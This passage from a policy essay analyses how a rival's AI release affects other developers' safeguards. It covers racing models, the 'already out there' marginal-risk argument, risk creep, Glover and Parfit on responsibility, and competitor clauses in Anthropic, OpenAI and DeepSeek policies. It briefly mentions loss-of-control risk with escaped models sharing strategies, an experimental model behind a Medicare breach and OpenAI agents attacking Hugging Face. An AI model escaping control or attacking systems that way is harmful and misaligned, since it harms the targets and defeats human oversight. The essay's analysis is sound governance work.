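Whether it waits for the outcome depends on what waiting costs. Consider the case in which the two products are equally safe or unsafe (ρ = 1), with the same 20% risk, a test that catches 80% of unsafe products and a catastrophe that costs the firms five times one period's monopoly profit. If both are on the market, they share the profit or the loss. If one releases first and its product proves safe, it keeps a fixed share of the market after the other arrives. Giving the two periods equal weight, the formulas yield these expected profits per firm:

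| What the firms do in the first period | First mover would keep 60% | First mover would keep 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 0.22 each | 0.22 each |
| One releases, one waits | 0.28 for the first, 0.32 for the other | 0.44 for the first, 0.16 for the other |
| Both release | 0.30 each | 0.30 each |

If the first mover would keep 60% of the market, each firm does better to release when its rival waits and to wait when its rival releases, so one goes first and the other learns from it. At 80%, both release immediately and neither learns from the other in time. The switch happens at 62.5%. At higher levels of risk, the model also has cases in which neither firm releases because each hopes to learn at the other's expense, even though they would jointly earn more from a release.

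In the model, a firm may also follow a rival's release without learning anything from it. If tests are perfect, a firm can find out everything by waiting, and a rival's release adds no information. Together, the firms would then do best by both testing first, earning 0.40 each. But if the first mover would keep 80% of the market, each firm does better by releasing whatever its rival does, and both end up with 0.30. At 70% there are two stable outcomes, in which both wait or both release. Each firm releases only if it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by the fear of missing out. An observer might think the second firm released because the first release suggested that it was safe, when competitive pressure was the only reason.

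When two firms' products are more similar, each firm can learn more from the other's experience, but in the perfect-test case the firms are also more likely to race than to wait and learn. Similar products are more likely to both be safe, so the firms are more likely to compete in the market later, which makes an early lead more valuable.

The case for waiting depends on the optimistic assumption that an unsafe product will visibly fail within one period. If a dangerous model had a 10% chance of visible disaster each month, a rival would have to wait about 29 months to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail. At 1% a month, the wait would be about 25 years.

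The other strong assumption is that the first mover can end the harm from an unsafe product by withdrawing it. A developer can't do this after publishing open weights, which are an AI system's parameters that anyone can download. In the model, a firm that can't withdraw its product gains nothing from discovering that it is unsafe. A rival that waited still benefits because it can keep its own product off the market, but the first release continues to do harm.

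## When is "it is already out there" a sound argument?

A developer that doubts whether a system is safe may still copy a rival's release, on the grounds that the danger now exists whatever it does. This reasoning does not treat the release as evidence of safety. It works best when the rival's system is dangerous and badly guarded, because that leaves less harm for a follower to add. Written out in full, the argument is:

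1. A rival's system already offers a dangerous capability, with safeguards no stronger than the follower's would be.
2. Anyone who would misuse the follower's system could do the same harm with the rival's.
3. The follower's release would therefore leave the total harm about the same.
4. A developer need not give up a benefit, or pay for a safeguard, if doing so would leave the total harm about the same.
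5. The follower may therefore release.

The first two premises are factual and the fourth is moral. The third follows from the first two only if deliberate misuse is the only danger. The same argument can justify weakening the safeguards on a model already on sale. Several developers have written this version of the argument into their safety policies.

### Five meanings of "out there"

A rival's capability can be "out there" in at least five ways, and in some of them the rival can still take it back.

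| What the rival has done | Who can use the capability for harm | What the rival can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Built it privately | Its own staff, and anyone who steals the weights | Nearly everything, by locking up or deleting the model |
| Demonstrated it | The same people, though everyone now knows it is possible | Everything except that knowledge |
| Sold access | Customers, within the limits the rival sets | Future use, by restricting or ending access |
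| Published the method | Anyone with the data, chips and skill to repeat it | Very little, but repeating it takes time and money |
| Released the weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Almost nothing |

If the rival has only built or demonstrated the capability, outside attackers can't use it. A follower that then sells it is the first to make it available to them. A private model can still do harm by itself, as the experimental model behind the Medicare breach did, but that harm is no evidence that attackers already have what the follower plans to sell.

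A published method helps attackers, but few could use it quickly. If repeating the work would take them eighteen months, a rival that releases a finished model today gives them the capability eighteen months early, which leaves defenders that much less time to prepare.

Selling access to a model and releasing its weights are easy to confuse because both let the public use it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that the developer of a closed model can in theory restrict or block access when people misuse it. A developer that has released weights can ask hosting sites to stop distributing them, but it can't recall existing copies or stop people from sharing them. It also can't normally see what people do with the model, and users can remove the model's safeguards by training it further.

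A second supplier therefore adds risk even if its model is a perfect substitute for the first. Suppose a rival sells access to a dangerous model, and there is a 30% chance that misuse will force it to end access within the year. If the rival is the only supplier, ending access would end the harm. If a follower keeps selling an equivalent model, the harm continues in those 30% of cases. If the follower has released its model's weights, nobody can end the harm, whether or not the rival ends access.

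The argument is most plausible when the rival has released its model's weights. Even then, the released model's capabilities are fixed at release, and the follower's model is usually newer. The two may score about the same on general benchmarks but differ on the task an attacker needs help with.

### How risks combine

If models are equally capable and attackers all choose the one that helps them most, the risk depends only on the least guarded model. If one model refuses nothing, it makes no difference whether a second refuses 99% of dangerous requests or none. The "already out there" argument relies on these assumptions, which fit some kinds of misuse fairly well.

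Other dangers grow with each new model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. A second such model could double the risk. With ten, if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one loss of control is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The tenth model adds 0.91 percentage points, almost as much as the first, so its developer can't excuse it by pointing to the other nine.

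The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* makes a similar point with laboratories that alter dangerous viruses. A lab with poor security might have a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. That lab is no safer if another lab across town has equally poor security, and closing it would still lower the two labs' combined monthly risk by almost 1 percentage point.

*marginal risk is bs* also argues that, with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk (the risk it adds to what is already there) should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reader replied that this fails when several developers are each likely to cause the harm. If each developer had an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 96% with two developers and 99.2% with three. The third would add only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total.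 The arithmetic is correct, but it makes a developer's marginal risk smallest when the industry as a whole is most dangerous.

The 9.6% figure assumes that the ten models' risks are independent. If all ten had the same flaw and it showed up in the same circumstances, the total risk could stay close to 1%. It could also exceed 9.6% if escaped models amplified one another's harmful behaviour or exchanged code and strategies, as Williams and colleagues warn they might.

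When two models complement each other, the second release can help an attacker more than the first. Suppose an attack has two stages. One model succeeds at the first stage 90% of the time and at the second 5% of the time, and another model has the opposite strengths. An attacker with either model alone succeeds 4.5% of the time. An attacker with both can use the better model for each stage and succeed 81% of the time. Each developer could truthfully report that its own model was little help alone, yet the second release would raise the attacker's success rate by more than 76 percentage points.

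The number of accidents depends on how many people use each model. Williams and colleagues' examples of such accidents include bad medical advice, help with suicide and harm to users' mental health. Suppose a careless rival's model has 10 million users and seriously harms 20 per million each year, while a careful developer's model has 90 million users and seriously harms 10 per million. Together they seriously harm 1,100 people a year. If the careful developer lowers its safeguards to match the rival's, the total rises to 2,000, because most users weren't using the rival's model even though it was already out there.

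### When attackers would really switch

In their brief, Williams and colleagues set out three conditions for a developer to match a rival's weaker safeguards without increasing misuse, assuming the two models are equally capable. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and get no extra help from using both models. Williams and colleagues rate the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold.

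Developers don't always publicise dangerous capabilities, so attackers may not know which model would help them most and may use the best-known product. They may also lack the hardware and technical skill to move from a commercial service to open weights. If 80% of the attackers using a developer's model know of a less guarded alternative, and 75% of those could switch to it, then 60% would get help anyway, but the developer's safeguards would still stop the other 40%.

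The developer must also establish that the rival's model has the dangerous capability and that its safeguards are weaker. Both are difficult. Williams and colleagues note that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A company that can't settle that question about its own model will struggle to settle it about a rival's. What rivals publish may be incomplete or exaggerated, or may rest on tests that aren't comparable.

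Safeguards are harder still to judge from outside. A rival may keep some of them secret, and two companies may get equivalent protection from different techniques. Williams and colleagues say that companies also seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work. Open-weight models are the easiest to judge, because a follower can download and test them.

Suppose a developer had an 80% chance of being right about each of three things: the rival's capability, the rival's safeguards, and the claim that matching them would add no risk. It would be right about all three only 51% of the time. Williams and colleagues also warn that competitive pressure could bias a company toward overrating its own safeguards and underrating a rival's.

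A developer with several rivals has several chances to make this mistake. Suppose it compares itself with five well-guarded rivals, and each comparison has a 10% chance of wrongly showing that the rival is less protected. The chance of at least one such error is 41%, and one is enough for the developer to justify lowering its own safeguards. As in the unilateralist's curse, the outcome depends on the most permissive assessment. Once the developer has acted on the error, the next company can cite a model on the market that is in fact less guarded.

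### Marginal to what?

Kapoor and colleagues brought marginal risk into the debate over open weights in 2024 because researchers were showing that a model could produce dangerous information but not checking whether an attacker could find the same information on the web. They proposed six steps: identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily new defences could deal with it, and state the assumptions. They applied these steps to seven earlier studies and found the analysis incomplete in six.

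They also worked through two examples. In the automated search for software vulnerabilities, they judged that open models added little risk at the time, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. But they thought the added risk was considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, so in a sense the capability was already out there. However, people could adapt open models to depict a particular person, and anyone could use an adapted model to make the images without skill.

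Kapoor and colleagues did not offer this as a complete rule for deciding on releases. Their framework doesn't weigh benefits against risks, covers only dangers someone has thought of, and doesn't solve coordination problems between companies. They also allowed for several baselines, including older technology and closed models. The choice of baseline matters greatly when a developer compares its model with another developer's latest release.

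*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raised this problem a few months later. It favours using marginal risk for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, but notes that nobody has settled whether the baseline should include AI systems already in use, or those that rivals are expected to release. If the baseline includes expected releases, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

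Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe the two main baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies did not consistently say which one they used.

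Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of building a certain weapon with 2023 technology, 4% with the best model now available and 4.4% with a new one. The new model more than quadruples the risk compared with the pre-AI baseline of 1%, but raises it by only a tenth compared with the post-AI baseline of 4%. The post-AI figure is the right one for a developer judging what its release will change, provided the existing model stays available. Anyone judging how much danger such models have created, and whether that danger is acceptable, needs the pre-AI figure.

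The "already out there" argument lets the least careful company set the standard for everyone else. Other industries rarely treat a competitor's poor safety as a reason to relax their own. Williams and colleagues observe that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulation does compare systems, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Competition then tends to raise the standard, because each improvement becomes the minimum for the next system.

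Developers had still not agreed on a baseline by 2026. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists comparisons with human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's previous model and competitors' models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) restates the basic defence that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible. But it finds that most evaluations still don't make that comparison systematically.

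That framework decides how much scrutiny an open release needs by comparing its capability with that of the best closed models, and releases well below them get the least. As closed models improve, a release of the same capability therefore needs less scrutiny. This makes sense only if that capability has also become harmless or widely available without effective safeguards. If a closed model refuses an attacker's requests, the attacker doesn't have that model's capability, so an open model that lags well behind could still give the attacker something new.

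### Twelve small steps

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes what it calls risk creep in a June 2025 report. Several models may each add too little risk to cross any one company's threshold, while together they add a great deal.

If each step raises the total risk by 10% over the latest baseline, the risk doubles by the eighth step, and twelve steps multiply it by 1.1¹², or about 3.1. Six developers could take those twelve steps with only two each, and each could truthfully report that neither of its steps added more than 10%. Limiting steps to 5% slows the growth but doesn't stop it, since twelve such steps still multiply the risk by about 1.8.

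The steps also grow in absolute terms, because each is a tenth of a larger total. The twelfth adds almost three times as much risk as the first. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily make total risk grow exponentially. It argues that open-weight releases in particular should never depend on a comparison with a developer's previous open release, since nobody can withdraw either release.

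Repeated small increases in risk matter more when the starting risk is high. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Twelve successive 10% increases would raise a risk of one in a million a year to about three in a million, which most people would accept, but they would raise a risk of 2% a year to 6.3%.

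A first mover can produce the same result with one large step. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an irresponsible actor could release a risky model and shift the baseline for everyone. If that release triples the risk, followers that match it may measure their own added risk as close to zero, even though none of them would have released such a model first.

The Forum also sees problems with measuring everything against a fixed date. Developers that kept to the old standard could fall behind less careful ones, and threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. These are real objections to basing every safeguard on a fixed date, but a developer can still report both figures, one measured against that date and one against the present, so that a long series of small steps is at least visible.

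### If it makes no difference, can it be wrong?

Suppose a follower has checked all this, and its release would change nothing. The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this kind of case in a 1975 article, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In one of his examples, you are offered a job in a chemical weapons laboratory, and someone else will take it if you refuse. *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of Pomona College course notes, explains his distinction between acts that make no difference and acts whose effects are too small to notice.

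In Glover's example of effects too small to notice, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people are about to eat 100 beans each. Every bandit takes one bean from each plate. Nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, but together the bandits take all the food. Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is one whole lunch. He calls this the principle of divisibility. It applies to risk creep because a developer that raises the risk by an amount nobody can measure is still responsible for its share of the increase. A student in the class objected that when a city's whole population pollutes the air, each person's share may be too small to make anyone's conduct wrong. That objection doesn't excuse frontier developers, because there are only about half a dozen of them and each one's share is much larger.

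The chemical weapons job is a harder case, because the work gets done in full either way. Glover's notion of spirals covers some of these cases. A vote for a losing party doesn't change the election result, but a party that loses votes looks less worth supporting and may lose more. Similarly, a follower's release may add no direct harm but still make a difference through other people's decisions, by making a third developer more likely to follow or a ban harder to enforce. Notes from Pomona College (2021) record the worry that people would excuse terrible behaviour with specious claims that it made no difference.

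Derek Parfit considered a case with no such side effects. Two men shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot would have killed. Neither man's act changes the outcome, yet both seem to have done wrong. In 1984 Parfit concluded that it is a mistake to consider only the effects of individual acts. According to Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, he based this mainly on cases like the shooting, in which several acts over-determine the harm. Parfit reasoned similarly about a group of torturers, none of whom causes any victim noticeable pain. The New Statesman quotes his conclusion that "we must appeal to what the torturers together do". By this standard, a follower does wrong if its release is one of a set that together cause harm, even if the harm would have happened without it.

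Parfit (1988) took this back in *What We Together Do*, a rough draft. He wrote that the mistake had been his own and that we never need to appeal to what we do together. On his revised view, other people's acts are part of the circumstances in which each of us decides. Someone who produces the best outcome available in those circumstances acts rightly, even if the group acts wrongly because its members could have done better together.

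This does not necessarily excuse the follower, because Parfit also argues that people should decide by what they have reason to believe, weighing each possible effect by its probability. A gunman can rarely be sure that someone else's shot will kill. If each shot has a 90% chance of killing, the second raises the victim's chance of death from 90% to 99%, a tenth of what it would add alone. Likewise, a follower that is 90% sure attackers could use a rival's model instead should expect its own release to add a tenth of the harm it would do if it were the only such model, which may still be far too much if that harm is very large.

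Parfit also discusses a case from the philosopher Donald Regan in which two people get the best result if both choose B, the second-best if both choose A, and a bad one if they choose differently. If each expects the other to choose A, both will choose A, and neither can improve the result by switching alone. Two developers with weak safeguards could be stuck in the same way. Parfit thinks that two well-meaning people who understood the situation would both choose B, because it is the obvious option to coordinate on. Developers can also talk to each other, so a developer that cites a rival's weak safeguards should be able to show that it tried to get both companies to strengthen theirs.

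The two-gunmen problem also arises in law. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable, because they drop the usual test of whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's conduct. Williams and colleagues add that a developer may be at particular risk of liability if it recognised a risk, introduced safeguards and then weakened them because a competitor had, since it could no longer claim that the harm was unforeseeable. They leave open how courts would treat AI developers.

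Legal exposure would also affect what developers release. In the formula from Choi and his co-authors, a firm that accepts up to a 10% probability of danger would accept up to 18% if it expected a "no difference" defence to halve what it pays.

### Being the only one to blame

People also seem to care about their own responsibility for an outcome, separately from how likely it is. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) studies the unilateralist's curse in groups whose members share a goal but have different information. Its real-world example is the team that synthesised and published the genome of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, when other researchers might have held back for fear of misuse.

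Lewis and colleagues ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, plus three supplementary studies with 847. In some studies, elected politicians, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, while in others members of the public played games for money. Participants often caused a risky event when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others in the group might have known more.

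A second tendency counteracted the first. People disliked being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, so they sometimes declined to act even when the expected outcome looked desirable. This reluctance reduced rash decisions when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

Frontier AI fits that description well, since only a few companies can take each new step and their leaders often describe the stakes as extreme. So the reluctance should be strongest before the first move. A follower can no longer be solely responsible for bringing the capability into the world, which suggests that the first move removes a source of restraint for every later developer. This is an inference from the experiments, which tested whether people would cause an event, not whether they would repeat one. If it is right, a second developer may release a system that it would never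 have released first, even if it has learned nothing new about safety and faces no more competition than before.

A rival's earlier release may not remove all restraint on a follower. The follower is still the only company responsible for what happens to its own users, and if its model causes a disaster, few people will care that a similar one came out first.

### Safeguards that stop nobody

The "already out there" argument is sometimes right, and ignoring it in those cases would make people less safe. Williams and colleagues accept that a company may reasonably ask why it should spend time and resources on safeguards that don't make the world appreciably safer.

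Suppose a developer spends $10 million a year on a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. It turns away 1,000 attackers, but 990 of them get the same help from an open model that is just as good. The filter has therefore stopped ten attackers, at a cost of $1 million each. If the developer could stop 200 by spending that money to find and fix flaws in widely used software, keeping the filter would let 190 more attackers succeed. The filter also hinders legitimate users, including security staff testing their own systems.

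Strict safeguards can also drive users to less careful companies. If the careful developer in the accident example lost 30 million of its 90 million users to the careless rival, the number of people harmed each year would rise from 1,100 to 1,400. A slightly looser policy that kept those users might protect more people. Safety can therefore be a reason to respond to competitive pressure, though a company that wants to grow has an obvious interest in believing this.

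The defence works best when the alternative is an open model that attackers know about and can easily use, and when the safeguard blocks only help they could get from that model. It gives no reason to relax protection of the follower's own weights or its checks for loss of control, because these risks add up across models. The defence also depends on how the developer uses the savings. If it drops the filter and keeps the $10 million as profit, ten more attackers succeed, with no safety gain to offset the harm.

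## How do developers' safety policies respond to a rival's first move?

Several developers' published safety policies include competitor clauses, which make a developer's safeguards or delays depend on what other companies do. The table compares the main clauses.

| Policy | What sets the clause off | What the developer may or must then do | What the clause commits it to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
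| Anthropic, 2023 | A bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | May loosen its restrictions substantially | Its case for doing so, as far as possible |
| Anthropic, 2024–2025 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | The overall level of risk, including from its own models |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It has a significant lead, or all close rivals are demonstrably safe | Must delay until its own models are safe enough | Nothing specific |
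| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival builds or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards for that danger | The change, and evidence that it remains more protective than the rival |
| DeepSeek, December 2026 | Its model is weaker than the best open-weight or frontier models | May release it after less scrutiny | Nothing specific, though a model card gives reasons for each release |

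These clauses apply when a rival has made the world more dangerous or would gain if others waited. In these policies, then, developers rely on the "already out there" argument and on competitive pressure. They do not claim that a rival's release is evidence that a system is safe.

### From an extreme emergency to a standing exception

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards except in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help stop it. Anthropic said it would consult governments before loosening its restrictions. An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards would not have met this description.

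The second version, in October 2024, set a much lower bar for relaxing safeguards. A footnote said that Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reason given was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the risk. If it did lower its safeguards, Anthropic would also invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation. The clause stayed in the policy through 2025.

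Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped both the general promise and the exception. Anthropic now distinguishes between the safety measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do and a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

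The 2024 clause applied only if a rival had crossed a threshold or was about to. In 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise in anticipation of a rival's first move, writing that the situation it was worried about had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* had warned that companies might behave recklessly partly because they expected others to. Anthropic's change is open to that criticism, although preparing for a foreseeable problem is also an ordinary reason to revise a policy.

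### The case against stopping alone

Anthropic's main argument is that the risk to society depends on what all developers do together. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, the least careful developers would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public. The world could then be less safe than if that developer had carried on.

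Suppose four developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and a more careful fifth has a 1% chance. The total risk is 8.7%. If the careful developer pauses, the total falls to 7.8%. The pause would make the world less safe only if it raised each of the other four developers' risk from 2% to more than 2.25%, an increase of about an eighth.

An increase of that size is plausible. Customers might move to less careful companies, or rivals might lose a source of safety techniques they would have copied. But earlier safety research would remain available, and a company that stops training larger models can still study the ones it has. A short pause would also do much less damage than a long one. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human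 control?* Anthropic's argument is more persuasive against an open-ended pause, which its old promise could have required.

Companies that only believe they are careful can also make this argument. If each of the five developers in the example thought the others would be more dangerous without it, none would stop, and the risk would remain at 8.7%. Anthropic acknowledges that this is a collective action problem, in which each company's reasonable choice leaves everyone worse off. It would prefer to solve this by having third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough.

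Another objection is that the old promise put useful pressure on the company itself. A team has a strong reason to finish a safeguard if it knows the launch will stop without it. Anthropic counts this pressure among the policy's past successes and hopes to keep some of it by publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals against which it will grade its progress. It says the goals are not hard commitments. Missing one would be embarrassing, whereas missing a required safeguard under the old policy was supposed to stop training or deployment.

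### What Anthropic still promises

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 (2026), effective from 8 July, sets out the remaining commitments about competitors. The two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include the automation of research. Other dangers, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, would therefore not trigger either promise on their own.

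One promise applies when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Suppose it is six months ahead, needs nine months to make the model safe, and regards a lead of less than two months as insignificant. The promise then covers four months of delay, after which Anthropic would be free to go ahead with five months of safety work unfinished.

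The other promise applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and will delay until it can. The promise no longer applies if even one of those competitors can't make such an argument. If there are four relevant competitors and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to make one, the chance that all four can is 41%.

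Neither of these promises covers the case that most resembles a first move, in which a rival is close behind or already ahead and its safeguards are weak or unknown. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in such cases, but it says that it "would strongly consider pausing" and that reducing the risks from its models is a top priority. It added this point in version 3.1, in April 2026, and described that version's changes as mostly clarifications. Anthropic is free to hold back, but a rival or a regulator couldn't rely on it to do so.

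Two developers with promises like these could also reach a deadlock. If each waited for strong evidence that the other was safe before accepting a delay, neither would have to accept one first. Anthropic says companies should invest in demonstrations of safety that others can check, which could break the deadlock if one company is willing to go first.

Version 3.4 is stricter than the old policy in one respect. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its protections against its models helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and this plan doesn't depend on what its rivals do. The 2024 footnote would have allowed it to lower such protections after a rival's release. For the more advanced threat of novel weapons, Anthropic judges a model's contribution against a world where the best AI models are those of 2023, so a rival's later release can't make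 a new model look less dangerous by that measure.

### OpenAI's permission to loosen

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* classifies models that could cause severe harm as having High or Critical capability in a particular area, such as cybersecurity. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. If another developer builds or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but only in that area. For example, a rival's weak protection against cyberattacks would not justify OpenAI relaxing its protection against biological weapons.

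To adjust its safeguards in response to a rival's move, OpenAI has to confirm rigorously that the rival has made that move and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are. OpenAI says the requirement to stay more protective is meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

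That requirement sets no minimum gap. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and an equally capable rival's block 60%. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 61% and still be more protective, although almost eight times as many dangerous requests would get through. The condition about overall risk might prevent this. If 400 attackers would use only OpenAI's model, and each made one request, the number who got help would rise from 20 to 156, so OpenAI could hardly say that the change added no meaningful risk.

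The wording does limit a downward spiral. If every developer followed it, none could weaken its safeguards below those of the least protective developer in the industry. That minimum would fall for all of them only if the least protective developer weakened its safeguards for some other reason, or if a company without such a rule released a less protected model.

The framework also gives OpenAI a less conspicuous way to take rivals into account. When its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the model's capabilities, the safeguards themselves, and the baseline risk from other companies' deployments. For that baseline, it reviews public evidence of those companies' safeguards. The conditions on confirmation and public acknowledgement appear in a separate section on adjusting requirements, so OpenAI could decide that a safeguard is sufficient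 partly because similar models are already available, without describing this as an adjustment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but may redact or summarise it.

### The rewrite after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers legal requirements such as those of the EU's AI Act and leaves the Preparedness Framework in use. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It was also strengthening monitoring and introducing safeguards earlier in development, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. A less careful competitor could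 avoid that overhead, so a competitor clause might weaken this kind of safeguard.

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. By November 2026, it was releasing models that it rated Critical for cybersecurity. The GPT-6.2 system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, still sorts capabilities into High and Critical, so OpenAI was still using the framework's basic structure three months after announcing the rewrite. The announcement concerned stronger safeguards and leaves open whether a new version would keep the permission to loosen them.

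### Comparisons built into the thresholds

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, all among the twelve, have each made some allowance for what other developers do. In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that whether it adopted its own safety protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This reservation is broad and includes none of OpenAI's conditions.

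The other three put the comparison into their tests for dangerous capability. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it. In its threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, Amazon counted only help beyond what other publicly available research or tools provided. Microsoft considered how much a model added to existing tools and information, including open-weight models.

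A comparison of this kind can matter more than an explicit exception. When OpenAI uses its exception clause, it still classifies the model as dangerous and has to explain why it is lowering the safeguards. If the comparison is part of the definition of danger, a rival's release can keep a model below the threshold. The company then has no exception to announce, and it may never formally consider whether the safeguards were needed.

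### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer known for releasing its models' weights, uses comparison with other models as the main test in its December 2026 policy. A year earlier, it had released a model without reporting any pre-deployment safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* called the release extremely irresponsible if DeepSeek had really skipped the tests. It also warned that this would strengthen the case for American companies to cut corners, on the grounds that if dangerous models are going to exist anyway, they may as well release another.

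The new policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek classifies each candidate model separately in each of these areas, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains. A model could therefore be at the top level for cyberattacks and the bottom level for biology. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes the levels in detail:

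- **L1:** The model is below the strongest model in a reference set of open-weight models. DeepSeek may offer it as a service and publish its weights.
- **L2:** The model matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but is below a reference set of frontier models. DeepSeek must compare its risk with certain red lines, apply strict safeguards and get approval from its AI ethics committee. Before publishing the weights, it must also test the model with its external safeguards removed, and consider releasing it in stages.
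- **L3:** The model matches or exceeds the frontier reference. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis shows a safety margin, which it records internally.

Suppose DeepSeek has a model that scores 72 on a test of hacking ability. The strongest open-weight model scores 50 and the frontier reference is 70, and both rise by 15 points a year.

| Time | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier reference | Level of DeepSeek's model |
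|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50 | 70 | L3 |
| In two months | 52.5 | 72.5 | L2 |
| In 18 months | 72.5 | 92.5 | L1 |

The model is no safer at the end than at the start, and defences against hacking may not have improved. A single first move could have the same effect much faster. If a rival published the weights of a model that scored 75, DeepSeek's model would go from L3 to L1 as soon as DeepSeek added the rival's model to its reference set.

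Whether a rival's release changes DeepSeek's bar depends on how DeepSeek updates its reference sets. If it fixed them on a particular date, later releases would make no difference. But IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describes the L1 comparison as one with the strongest open-weight model at present. On that reading, the bar rises with each stronger open release, including releases by companies that did no safety testing. DeepSeek's own models could also raise it if they are in the set.

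A stronger open-weight model is a better reason to move down a level than a stronger model behind filters and monitoring, which may be of no use to attackers, because they can already download the open-weight one. The restricted model would still raise the frontier reference and could move DeepSeek's model from L3 to L2. DeepSeek could then publish the weights without recording the safety margin that L3 requires, though it would still need the red-line analysis and the committee's approval.

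The drop to L1 removes more of the protection, because L1 requires neither the red-line analysis nor the committee's approval. A developer just behind the open-weight leader could therefore keep releasing stronger models at L1, as long as the leader released first each time. Only a model that equalled or passed the leader's would need the analysis and approval.

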